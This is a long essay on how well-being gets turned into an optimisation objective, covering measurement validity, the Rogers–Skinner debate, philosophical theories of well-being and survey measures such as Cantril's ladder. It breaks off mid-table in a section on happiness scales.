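# Who decides what counts as a good outcome when a system optimises for human well-being

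## How a value becomes a number that a system can optimise

An optimising system predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action with the highest score. A streaming service does this when it orders films by expected viewing time, as does hospital software that offers extra care to the patients with the highest predicted costs. Viewing time and costs are easy to count. Some people have proposed a much larger target, human well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2018 that well-being should be the goal of AI, and that Jan Leike, then head of the Superalignment lab at OpenAI, said that AI should optimise for "flourishing". A government optimises in much the same way when it picks social programmes by their predicted effect on employment or life satisfaction.

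Before a system can optimise for well-being, someone has to define it as a quantity and decide whose well-being counts and how a gain to one person compares with a loss to another. These are judgments about what is good rather than predictions about what will happen, so it matters a great deal who makes them.

### Prediction and objective

An optimising system that deals with people has two parts. One is a model of behaviour, which predicts, for example, who will come to a clinic if the city opens it at a given site, and how they will fare afterwards. The other is the objective, the quantity that the system's builders want to maximise. The system uses the objective to rank the predicted results.

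Centaur is an example of the first part. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices those people made. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scores, this was typically about 64 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and about 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had built for single tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when the experimenters replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, or added a third option to a gambling task with two.

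*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts people's choices well but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. An optimising system could do without such a theory as long as the predictions held up. It would, however, need to forecast how a new policy affects people's lives, and not only which option they pick in an experiment. Even those forecasts would not rank the outcomes. Centaur can estimate the chance that a woman accepts a gamble, but its training did not cover whether accepting would be good for her.

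### The judgements inside the formula

A simple objective for a system of this kind looks like this:

choose action *a* to maximise Σᵢ *w*(*i*) × *m*(*x*(*i*, *a*))

Here *x*(*i*, *a*) is the predicted result for person *i* if the system takes action *a*. The measure *m* turns that result into a number, and *w*(*i*) is the weight that person gets. For each action, the system multiplies each person's number by their weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the largest total. The value of *x* comes from prediction, and the people who wrote the formula chose everything else, including the list of actions the system compares.

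Someone must first decide whose well-being the sum includes. A city could count only its taxpayers, all its residents, or its residents and the commuters who breathe its air. Anyone left out has a weight of zero, whatever happens to them. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of its users, its developers and society, and they want designers to consider non-users too.

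Giving everyone equal weight is itself a choice, and it can change which action scores higher. Suppose one person has a life satisfaction of 2 out of 10 and three others have 8. A system predicts, with perfect accuracy, that action A would raise the first person from 2 to 4 and action B would raise each of the other three from 8 to 9. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 3 points to 2. If the unhappiest person gets double weight, A scores higher, by 4 to 3, even though the predictions are the same.

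Choosing to add the same four people's scores is also a judgement. In a sum, enough small gains to comfortable people can outweigh a large gain or loss to a miserable one. A system could instead maximise the lowest score, or reject any action that pushes someone below a set minimum. A serious defence of the sum is that it counts everyone's gain, whereas maximising the lowest score would mean choosing A even if B helped three million people instead of three. But adding scores assumes that a point is worth the same in every life, which is a big assumption for something like self-reported satisfaction.

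Which option a forecast favours can also depend on how far ahead it looks. A job scheme may look good after six months, and a programme for small children only after twenty years. Van der Maden and colleagues note that well-being changes slowly while AI systems go through their optimisation cycles fast. A system that adjusts itself every week will therefore mostly learn from whatever changes within a week. Somebody also has to decide how much a healthy year two decades from now counts relative to a healthy year today.

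### From a construct to a measure

The remaining term, *m*, causes most of the problems. The quantitative social sciences have the clearest vocabulary for it, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) urges computer scientists to adopt. A construct is something we want to know about but cannot observe directly, such as well-being, health or socioeconomic status. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for it. Operationalisation means turning the construct into a procedure that yields a number, and construct validity is how well the resulting measure captures the construct.

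Socioeconomic status is one example. The crudest way to measure it is to equate it with income, which misplaces an artist with a low income and a large inheritance. Measuring income also requires assumptions. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, which reduced her benefit. The mistake was in the procedure for calculating monthly income, not in the concept itself.

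Jacobs and Wallach separate two tests. Reliability is whether the same thing gets the same number twice. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that his teaching had changed that much. Validity is harder to establish, and they split it into seven aspects. Suppose a city measures well-being by whether a person has a job:

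- *Face validity* is whether the scores look plausible at all. These mostly would.
- *Content validity* is whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing besides. This one omits pain, loneliness and what the job is like.
- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct that have already passed scrutiny, for instance a well-tested questionnaire.
- *Discriminant validity* fails when the scores track some different construct. Employment figures partly track the local demand for labour.
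- *Predictive validity* is whether the scores forecast related things that are not part of the measure, such as how people sleep.
- *Hypothesis validity* is whether the scores bear out substantive claims about the construct. A widow who keeps her job registers no loss.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what happens to the world once people act on the scores, and whether they would want to live in that world.

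Validity is a matter of degree, and establishing it takes argument as well as statistics. The same problem arises when the measuring instrument is an AI, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that act as judges. That paper also distinguishes random from systematic error, which matters for the formula above because random errors tend to cancel when a system adds up measurements of thousands of people, while systematic errors do not. The hospital software in the opening paragraph made a systematic error by using the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and adding more patients to the data would not have fixed this. In the case that Jacobs and Wallach describe, only 18 per cent of the patients whom the software selected were Black, and Black patients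 with the same predicted costs as white patients were not in the same state of health.

Some disagreements about measures are disagreements about values. Two officials may argue over whether a questionnaire captures life satisfaction, or over whether the city should care about life satisfaction, and it is easy to mistake the second argument for the first. This happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics showed that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The vendor replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both were correct, and later papers showed that no such score can satisfy both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The remaining dispute was over which kind of fairness to uphold. Jacobs and Wallach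 argue that people should conduct such disputes openly as disputes about values, because mathematical language shuts out the people the system affects most. The same confusion can arise over measures of well-being, since philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or having certain goods.

### One forecast, three winners

A hypothetical city can afford one of three programmes and has a forecaster that is never wrong. The figures are invented. The life satisfaction figure is the average change in residents' scores on a scale from 0 to 10, with each resident weighted equally.

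| Programme | More people in work | Life satisfaction (points) | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job placement | 40 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Pain clinics | 5 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Neighbourhood groups | 0 | 0.20 | 15 |

The system funds job placement if *m* is employment, the neighbourhood groups if *m* is life satisfaction, and the pain clinics if *m* is healthy years. Better forecasting would not help anyone choose *m*, because the effects of each programme are already known.

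Combining all three measures into one index moves the judgement from the choice of measure to the choice of weights, where fewer people will notice it. One way to combine them is to divide each figure by the highest in its column, so that the best programme on each measure gets 1, and add up the rows. The pain clinics then win with 1.63, ahead of job placement with 1.42 and the groups with 1.25. But if life satisfaction counts double, the groups beat the clinics by 2.25 to 2.13, and if employment counts double, job placement wins easily.

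This does not make prediction unimportant. Had job placement really put 4 people in work and not 40, the clinics would have come first even on employment. And if one programme had led in every column, the city could have skipped the argument about measures altogether. Facts can also change what people value: an official who learns that the new jobs leave people exhausted may lose interest in employment as a target. One could even have a model predict which programme the residents would vote for. That would add a useful fourth column to the table, but the decision to let the fourth column settle the matter would still not be a prediction. (All of this assumes that the measures stay as good as they were once people start to pursue them. Goodhart's law is the observation that they tend not to.)

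### Rogers and Skinner

The division between predicting behaviour and choosing ends was already argued over publicly in the 1950s, when the predictions came from questionnaires and laboratory experiments. B. F. Skinner and Carl Rogers, two of the best-known American psychologists, debated it on 4 September 1956 at the annual meeting of the American Psychological Association in Chicago. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, explained conduct by its environment and its consequences. Rogers had founded client-centred therapy, in which the therapist declines to direct the client. *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956).

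Skinner and Rogers agreed that science was steadily increasing the power to "influence, change, mold—in a word, control—human behavior", as Skinner put it in a passage quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (2021) page. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, a paper from the same period, Rogers listed what psychologists could already do: get people to report judgements that contradicted their own eyes, identify unreliable department-store employees with a pencil-and-paper test, and set up conditions at home or at work that reliably produce either confident or submissive people.

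They disagreed about what to do with this power. According to Dooley's reconstruction in *Kuhn and Psychology*, Skinner held that all people control others and are controlled themselves. He thought persuasion and inducement differ from coercion only in how effective or conspicuous they are, and that people approve of the milder methods because these preserve an illusion of choice. He said the fear of control had led to "the blind rejection of intelligent planning for a better way of life". He wanted a scientific picture of human nature to guide judgements about which kinds of control are acceptable, and he expected despotism to be among the first kinds rejected.

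Rogers answered that a science can compare means to a goal but cannot supply the goal, which "always and necessarily lies outside the scope of the scientific effort". Engineers, for example, can work out the best way to build a bridge once somebody has decided that there should be one. He accepted that behaviour, seen scientifically, has prior causes, but held that responsible choice is an equally prominent fact of life. He cited evidence from therapy that clients become rigid and defensive when therapists manipulate them, and more open and creative when therapists refuse to do so. Skinner replied that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world, so he did not believe that such clients were directing themselves.

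Dooley concludes that Rogers and Skinner talked past each other, each arguing by the standards of his own school. That seems right about freedom of the will. On the narrower question of ends, Rogers has the stronger argument. The three programmes show that a complete science of behaviour could fill in every cell of the table without settling which column to choose. Skinner returned to the question of who will exert the control in an essay excerpted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page *Cumulative Record. Chapter 32*. He wrote that people should ask instead under what conditions anyone acts like a tyrant and under what conditions like a person of good will. That is a good research question, but a researcher would have to decide what counts as tyranny and what counts as good will before studying it.

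Skinner's other point still holds, however, because even if a city declines to choose among the programmes, employers, landlords and advertisers will go on shaping its residents' lives, with objectives of their own. Rogers was not neutral either. He wanted people to be open, independent and self-directing, and he thought that psychologists knew how to produce such people. He left the choice of direction to educators and, more broadly, to the community, but did not explain how a community should choose when its members disagree.

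## What makes a life go well

Rogers's ideal of the self-directing person rests on a view of what well-being is. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to what is good only because it leads to something else. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives the example of wealth, which is valuable only for what it brings. Much of what public systems count, such as income and clinic appointments, is also a means in this sense.

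*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of well-being into three families, and this classification is still the standard one. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the one that makes her happiest. According to desire theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires over her lifetime. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them.

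The classification has critics. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a broader one, and Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, separates the question of which things are good for people from the easily confused question of what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both recommend an evening with friends, one because it is pleasant and the other because the person wants it. Their advice differs only when the person could have a more pleasant evening that she does not want.

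### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. A system that fully optimised for this would give each person the most pleasant experiences it could, for as long as it could. It would support their friendships, work and true beliefs only as far as these caused pleasure, and would drop them if something else caused more.

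Duration is a problem for the view that pleasure alone makes a life go well. Kraut (2024) discusses a creature he calls McTaggart's oyster, which feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for a very long time. If a marvellous human life of 85 years scores 100 points a year and the oyster's life scores one point a year, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 8,500 years. Some people accept that result. John Stuart Mill avoided it by holding that some pleasures are of a higher quality, so that no amount of the lower ones can match them. But if the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, and not because it is more pleasant, then pleasantness is not the only thing that makes a life go well.

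Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit doubts that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy share any common feeling, and he describes a version of hedonism in which one experience is better than another if the person, knowing both, prefers it. His example is Freud, who refused pain-killing drugs near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A system built on Bentham's hedonism would have tried to give him the drugs, while one built on the preference version would have let him refuse them.

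The usual test for hedonism is Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974). A machine can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and believe that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things rather than just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. In 1989 he added another case. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life in which critics only pretend to admire her work, her husband is secretly unfaithful and her children detest her, even if she never finds out.

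The philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original experience machine case to 79 people, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in, according to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). But people might refuse for reasons other than a preference for reality. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the case, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

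People may also refuse to plug in because they prefer the life they already have. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and to choose whether to leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when given no details about real life, 13 per cent when it meant a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. People who valued reality for its own sake should have left for Monaco in large numbers. De Brigard concluded that the reluctance to plug in comes from this preference for the existing state of things, known as status quo bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) names risk aversion as another possible cause.

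These results are weaker than they look. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version went to only 24 students, so one student's answer accounts for the difference between 54 and 50 per cent. Status quo bias also works in both directions, favouring the machine in the reversed case.

Weijers (2014) tried to design a fairer case. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55 per cent of 82 people said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Rowland objected that Boris's machine life is far more enjoyable, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could choose it. When he made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people, 73 chose real life.

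Rowland gave people no option to answer "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a severe flaw. The flaw seems less severe because Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that the two lives were equally good. A better objection is that if pleasure is equal, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should pick reality, since they lose no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, and Weijers's shows that many would give up reality for enough pleasure. Hedonism requires that weight to be zero, so on balance the surveys still count against it, although a majority can be wrong about what is good for people.

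Much of the value people place on living in reality may come from having their family and friends there. In his 2018 survey, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought they should enter an experience machine. In a second group of 101, whom he told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so.

### Getting what one wants

A desire theory counts a desire as fulfilled when what is desired actually happens, whether or not the person ever knows. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants in the experience machine, but a desire theorist has to approve of the machine for someone who wants to be in it. Crisp attributes the popularity of desire theories to welfare economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas economists could infer preferences from people's choices.

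The simplest desire theory says that a person's life goes better whenever any of their desires is fulfilled, but this counts too many desires. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that everyone believes to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so he considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, a man in exile who tried to be a good father is worse off if his mistakes ruin his children's lives, even if he never finds out.

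Adding up fulfilled desires causes a worse problem. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives you an extremely strong desire for another injection every morning. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the supply will never run out. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict, but thousands of intense, promptly fulfilled desires outweigh that preference. A theory that sums desires therefore implies that the first injection made your life better. A system that fully optimised for the sum could raise its score by giving people what they want or by giving them strong desires that take little to satisfy, and the second method will often be easier.

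Parfit's remedy is to count only global desires, meaning desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You do not want to live as an addict, so satisfying your cravings does not make your life go better. But global desires can also be a poor guide to well-being, because people form them in circumstances they did not choose. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often limit their desires to what seems possible. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme told them about their situation.

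A system that fulfilled desires would do little for these women, who have adapted to having few options, and would have more resources left for people whose unmet desires take more to satisfy. But adaptation is not always a loss. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has also adjusted her wants to her options, and nobody should tell her that her new life is a mistake. Whether adaptation is a loss depends on how a person came to want what she wants and what else was open to her, and her present desires may not reveal either.

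The standard reply is to count the desires people would have if they were fully informed. Crisp describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay there rather than become a cook or a gardener outside, because he has no idea what those lives are like. If he would prefer being a gardener once he knew what it was like, then perhaps that life is better for him. This approach helps when people lack information, but it helps less with a woman who knows that other women go to school and has learned to think that school is not for people like her.

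The reply also raises a problem for the theory. If the monk would want the garden but does not actually want it, moving him there fulfils no desire he has. Crisp argues that a theory on which the move still benefits him has become an objective list theory that uses desires as evidence of what is good for him. The monk's contentment in the monastery is also poor evidence that he is better off there. Parfit points out that a person who chooses between a party and an evening with *King Lear* may never regret her choice, whichever she makes, so her lack of regret cannot show that she chose the better evening. Many of De Brigard's students who imagined staying in the machine may have been content in the same way.

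### Goods that people may not want

Information does not guarantee sensible desires either. John Rawls imagined a person who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics but keeps counting. On an informed-desire theory, this could be the best life for him. Philosophers who find that absurd tend to adopt an objective list theory. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity.

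A system that fully optimised for such a list would supply as much of these goods as it could, and protect people from the bad things, whether or not they asked. It would move the grass counter from the park to a mathematics department. Suppose he proves an important theorem there, takes no pleasure in it, and misses the grass every day. The list theorist has to hold that the proof makes him better off in at least one respect. Many people feel that a good cannot benefit someone much if he is completely indifferent to it, and they call the theory élitist. Some philosophers accept that it is élitist but deny that this makes it false.

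One can also combine the theories. Parfit ends by suggesting that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things, and that either half may have little or no value without the other. A formula for this would multiply the two halves instead of adding them, so that a zero for either gives a zero overall. The unhappy mathematician and the man on the lawn would then both score zero. That seems to me roughly right about the mathematician but too harsh about the man on the lawn, who at least enjoys himself.

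Whoever writes an objective list of what makes a life go well can rely only on considered judgement. Crisp replies that hedonists and desire theorists rely on it too, since no experiment shows that pleasure is the only good. He adds that a theory of well-being does not by itself tell anyone what to do. One can believe that a man who spends his life counting blades of grass is wasting it, and also believe that nobody may interfere with him. But if the builders of an optimising system make a theory of well-being its objective, the system does whatever the theory ranks highest, unless they add a separate rule against it.

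### Capabilities and human nature

Sen proposed a different target in a 1979 lecture, in which he distinguished functionings from capabilities. Functionings are the things a person does and is, such as taking part in public life or being well nourished. Capabilities are the functionings she has a real opportunity to achieve. A woman who fasts and a woman who starves may be equally undernourished, but the first could eat. A system that optimised for capabilities would widen people's real options and let them decide how to use them. Targeting capabilities also avoids the problem of adaptive preferences, because a village without clean water lacks an option whether or not anyone there complains.

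Options are hard to count, however. Ten more brands of breakfast cereal do not make up for the loss of a vote, so somebody must judge which options matter. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and asked governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each. Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion. If builders made a system maximise the number of people above Nussbaum's thresholds, it would have a reason to neglect those furthest below, because raising them takes the most resources. Under the capability approach, someone who has every opportunity but is miserable also gets the highest possible score. Its defenders can accept this because they are mainly describing what a society owes its members, which may be the chance of a good life rather than a good life itself.

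Perfectionism, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that things are good for people because they develop or complete what is characteristically human. Aristotle took that to be the exercise of reason, and concluded that the good life is one of reasoning and acting well, in accordance with the virtues. A perfectionist system would therefore train people's minds and characters, and would count an idle, contented life as a failure. But being a good example of a human being may not make someone's life good for them. Crisp notes that a person could admit that virtue makes someone a fine specimen and still insist that her own good lies in pleasure or power.

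### Well-being, moral goodness and usefulness

An act can be morally good without being good for the person who does it. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the giver. A man who takes a beating to protect a stranger has acted well but is worse off. Parfit gives the opposite example of someone who, knowing the facts, most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. A desire theorist may have to admit that such a life would be best for him, but can still condemn it as immoral.

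A person's usefulness to others is separate from both their well-being and their virtue. A warehouse worker whose back is giving out may be very useful to customers and to the schools his taxes fund, while the job is bad for him. He also need not be virtuous to help fund the schools, since his employer deducts the tax before paying him.

"Productive citizenship" describes this sort of usefulness, but showing that it is part of a person's well-being takes a further argument. Work may make the man happier, he may want to contribute, or contributing may belong on the list of goods, as Aristotle's view of virtue would suggest. The first two claims need evidence about this particular man. The third is a philosophical claim about everyone, and it would cover a daughter's unpaid care for her father at least as well as warehouse work. One test is to imagine a programme that raises the man's output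 and changes nothing else in his life, including his pleasures, friendships, health and whether he gets what he wants. If he is no better off, the output was valuable as a means, or to other people.

A government can have good reasons to want productive citizens, whose taxes help pay for services such as pain clinics. But if it records their output as their well-being, it hides a possible conflict between their interests and those of the people who benefit from their work.

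### Religious and communal lives

Many people do not define a good life mainly by their own satisfaction. Thomas Aquinas held that perfect happiness consists in seeing God and cannot be reached in this life, so no survey could measure it. Buddhist teaching traces suffering to craving, so on that view a system that satisfied ever more cravings would lead people away from a good life.

A believer may want to fast because she thinks God asks it of her. A desire theorist who treats her faith as one of her preferences reverses this reasoning by saying that fasting is good for her because she wants to do it. Parfit draws the same contrast about deception, which is bad for us either because we do not want to be deceived or for some reason that explains why we do not want to be. A system that treats the believer's faith as a preference could score itself equally well for helping her fast or for getting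 her to stop wanting to. An objective list could include closeness to God, but many believers would not accept weighing that against hobbies.

Communal conceptions of well-being raise a further problem because the good they describe may not divide into individual shares. In the southern African idea of *ubuntu*, a person becomes fully a person through others. The members of a village congregation, for example, could each earn more and report higher satisfaction in a distant city. A system that maximises the sum of individual scores would help them all to move, and the total would rise even as the congregation ceased to exist. Their sadness at losing their shared life would lower the scores a little for a while, but the scores would not include the loss itself.

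Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resists the idea that one person's well-being can be part of another's. On his reading of Aristotle, my good can depend on my friend's good without my friend's good being part of mine. A theory that attributes well-being only to individuals can therefore account for much of what communities provide. This will not satisfy someone who believes that a congregation matters in its own right, and philosophers still dispute whether a group can have well-being.

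### Why the disagreements grow

In everyday cases the theories mostly agree. Treating a child's toothache ends her pain, gives her what she wants, and lets her eat, sleep and learn again. Clean water, friends and safety from violence are good on every theory, and few religions object to them. An official who can only choose between dental clinics, water pipes and evening classes may never have to choose between Bentham's theory and Aristotle's. There are exceptions, such as Freud's refusal of painkillers, but most of the work of public services doesn't involve them.

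The theories agree because the goods they value tend to occur together in ordinary lives. People enjoy their friends, want to have them and are better for knowing them. An optimising system with enough power can produce one of these goods without the others. Suppose a system has ten hours to spend on someone. It can use all ten to help her make a friend, which brings her 5 units of pleasure, or it can provide a drug that brings her 5 units for each hour of its effort. While the drug is unavailable, a system that maximises pleasure and one that maximises friendship both help her make a friend. Once it is available, the pleasure-maximising system spends all ten hours on the drug, producing 50 units of pleasure and no friend.

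The only change in this example is that the system has one more option. The more options a system can search, the more likely it is to find one that easily supplies the good it counts but not the others. For a desire theory that option might be Parfit's morning injection, and for a list that includes knowledge it might be compulsory lessons that everyone hates. Parfit's combined theory is less vulnerable to this, since it assigns little or no value to pleasure without worthwhile activity, or to worthwhile activity that nobody wants. Even then, a system could raise its score by making people want whatever is on the list, although Parfit's list of bad things includes being manipulated.

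## How well-being is measured, and what each measure leaves out

To optimise for well-being under any of these theories, a system needs data on how people's lives are going, and most of that data comes from surveys. Researchers ask people to judge their lives as a whole, to report how they feel, or to rate several areas of life separately. Each method fits one family of theories best. None fits exactly, because surveys record what people believe about their lives. For example, a woman who doesn't know her husband is unfaithful will answer as if he were faithful.

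### Ladders, feelings and lists

Each year, the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people in each country to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The top step is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom step is the worst, and people say which step they are on now. Researchers call this question Cantril's ladder. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by their average answer over three years.

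The ladder suits a desire theory that counts people's desires about their lives as a whole, since each person decides what her best possible life would be and how far her own falls short. It also shares that theory's problem with adaptive preferences, because people who have never known anything better can put themselves on a high step.

Many surveys use a shorter question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People seem to answer it differently from the ladder question. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, cite research in which people who answered the ladder question thought mainly about money and social status. They also analysed answers to both questions from about 197,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, satisfaction correlated more closely than the ladder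 with people's answers about health, meaning, relationships and other parts of life. The gap was small in Israel (0.45 against 0.42) and larger in the Philippines (0.36 against 0.23).

They conclude that satisfaction is the better single measure, but that follows only if the other answers are a good guide to well-being. The explanation about money also fits badly with the finding that, in 14 of the 22 countries, satisfaction was the closer match even for answers about financial worries.

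Hedonism requires different data. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. In a 2010 study, the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert asked people "How are you feeling right now?" and had them answer on a sliding scale from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings during each one. Researchers can multiply each rating by the length of the episode and add up the results to get something close to Bentham's sum of pleasure, as long as equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of pleasure.

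Gallup uses a cheaper version, asking people yes-or-no questions about whether they laughed, enjoyed themselves or learned something interesting the day before, and whether they felt worried, sad or angry. Helliwell and colleagues do not rank countries by these answers, because emotions depend on the day's events while the ladder reflects the circumstances of a whole life. A hedonist could reply that a life is made of such days. But reports of feelings omit everything that does not affect how people feel, so a contented man in Nozick's tank would score close to 100.

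Measuring well-being by an objective list requires questions about each good on the list. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele devised an index with two questions in each of six areas. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 202,898 people in 22 countries. Each answer is a number from 0 to 10, and the score is the unweighted average of all twelve.

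| Area | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy they usually feel |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things they do are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more of it later |
| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
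| Financial stability | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often about safety, food or housing (10 means never) |

The areas in the index come from a list of goods, but people rate themselves on each one. A hermit who is content to have no friends can score 10 on relationships, and a bully who thinks well of himself can score 10 on character. VanderWeele and colleagues include a person's community and surroundings in their definition of flourishing, but leave them out of the index because cultures agree less about what makes a good community or government than about what is good for an individual. They leave out spiritual well-being for a similar reason.

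### Which countries and people are doing well

The choice of measure changes which countries appear to be doing well. The table compares the flourishing index with the latest ladder scores for eight of the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study and gives each country's rank among the 22.

| Country | Flourishing index (VanderWeele and colleagues) | Place | Ladder (Helliwell and colleagues) | Place |
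|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.10 | 1 | 5.62 | 14 |
| Israel | 7.87 | 2 | 7.19 | 2 |
| Mexico | 7.64 | 4 | 6.97 | 3 |
| Egypt | 7.32 | 7 | 3.86 | 22 |
| Tanzania | 7.19 | 9 | 3.90 | 21 |
| Sweden | 7.10 | 13 | 7.26 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 6.79 | 20 | 6.69 | 8 |
| Japan | 5.89 | 22 | 6.13 | 13 |

Israel and Mexico do well on both measures, but Egypt drops from 7th on the first to last on the second, while Sweden rises from 13th to first. Across all 22 countries, the rank correlation between the published averages is about 0.02, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A government looking for a successful country to copy would therefore choose Indonesia using the first measure and Sweden using the second.

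Some of this may come from the way people answer surveys. VanderWeele and colleagues decline to call their averages rankings because translation, season, interview mode and local habits of using a scale can all shift them. For example, Japanese respondents tend to choose numbers near the middle, although Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers. Differences between the two surveys cannot fully explain the results, because the measures diverge even within one survey. Tanzanians in the Global Flourishing Study also answered the ladder question, and its average correlation with their other answers was only 0.21, according to Padgett and colleagues.

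The disagreement also depends on the flourishing index used and the countries compared. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, found a correlation of 0.75 between the ladder and a different flourishing index. Even so, the ladder's top three countries, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, ranked 13th, 22nd and 12th on that index, and New Zealand ranked first.

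Later waves of the Global Flourishing Study follow the same people over time and add mainland China. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that 62 per cent of first-wave participants also took part in the second wave, ranging from 23.5 per cent in Hong Kong to 90.5 per cent in China. The researchers reweight the data to account for dropout, but if the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed in ways the weights miss, comparisons between countries become less reliable in the later waves.

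The choice of measure also affects comparisons within a population. Averaged across the 22 countries, the flourishing index stays at about 7.0 from age 18 to 49 and then rises to 7.36 among people over 80, while ratings of physical health fall with age. A system that directed help to the worst-off age group would help the young if it used the index and the old if it used physical health.

### The distance between two answers

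All these comparisons use averages, and an average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that survey answers cannot support this. At best, the answers put people in order. Suppose two groups describe their happiness as low, middle or high:

| | Low | Middle | High | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 3, 4 |
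|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.30 | 2.90 |
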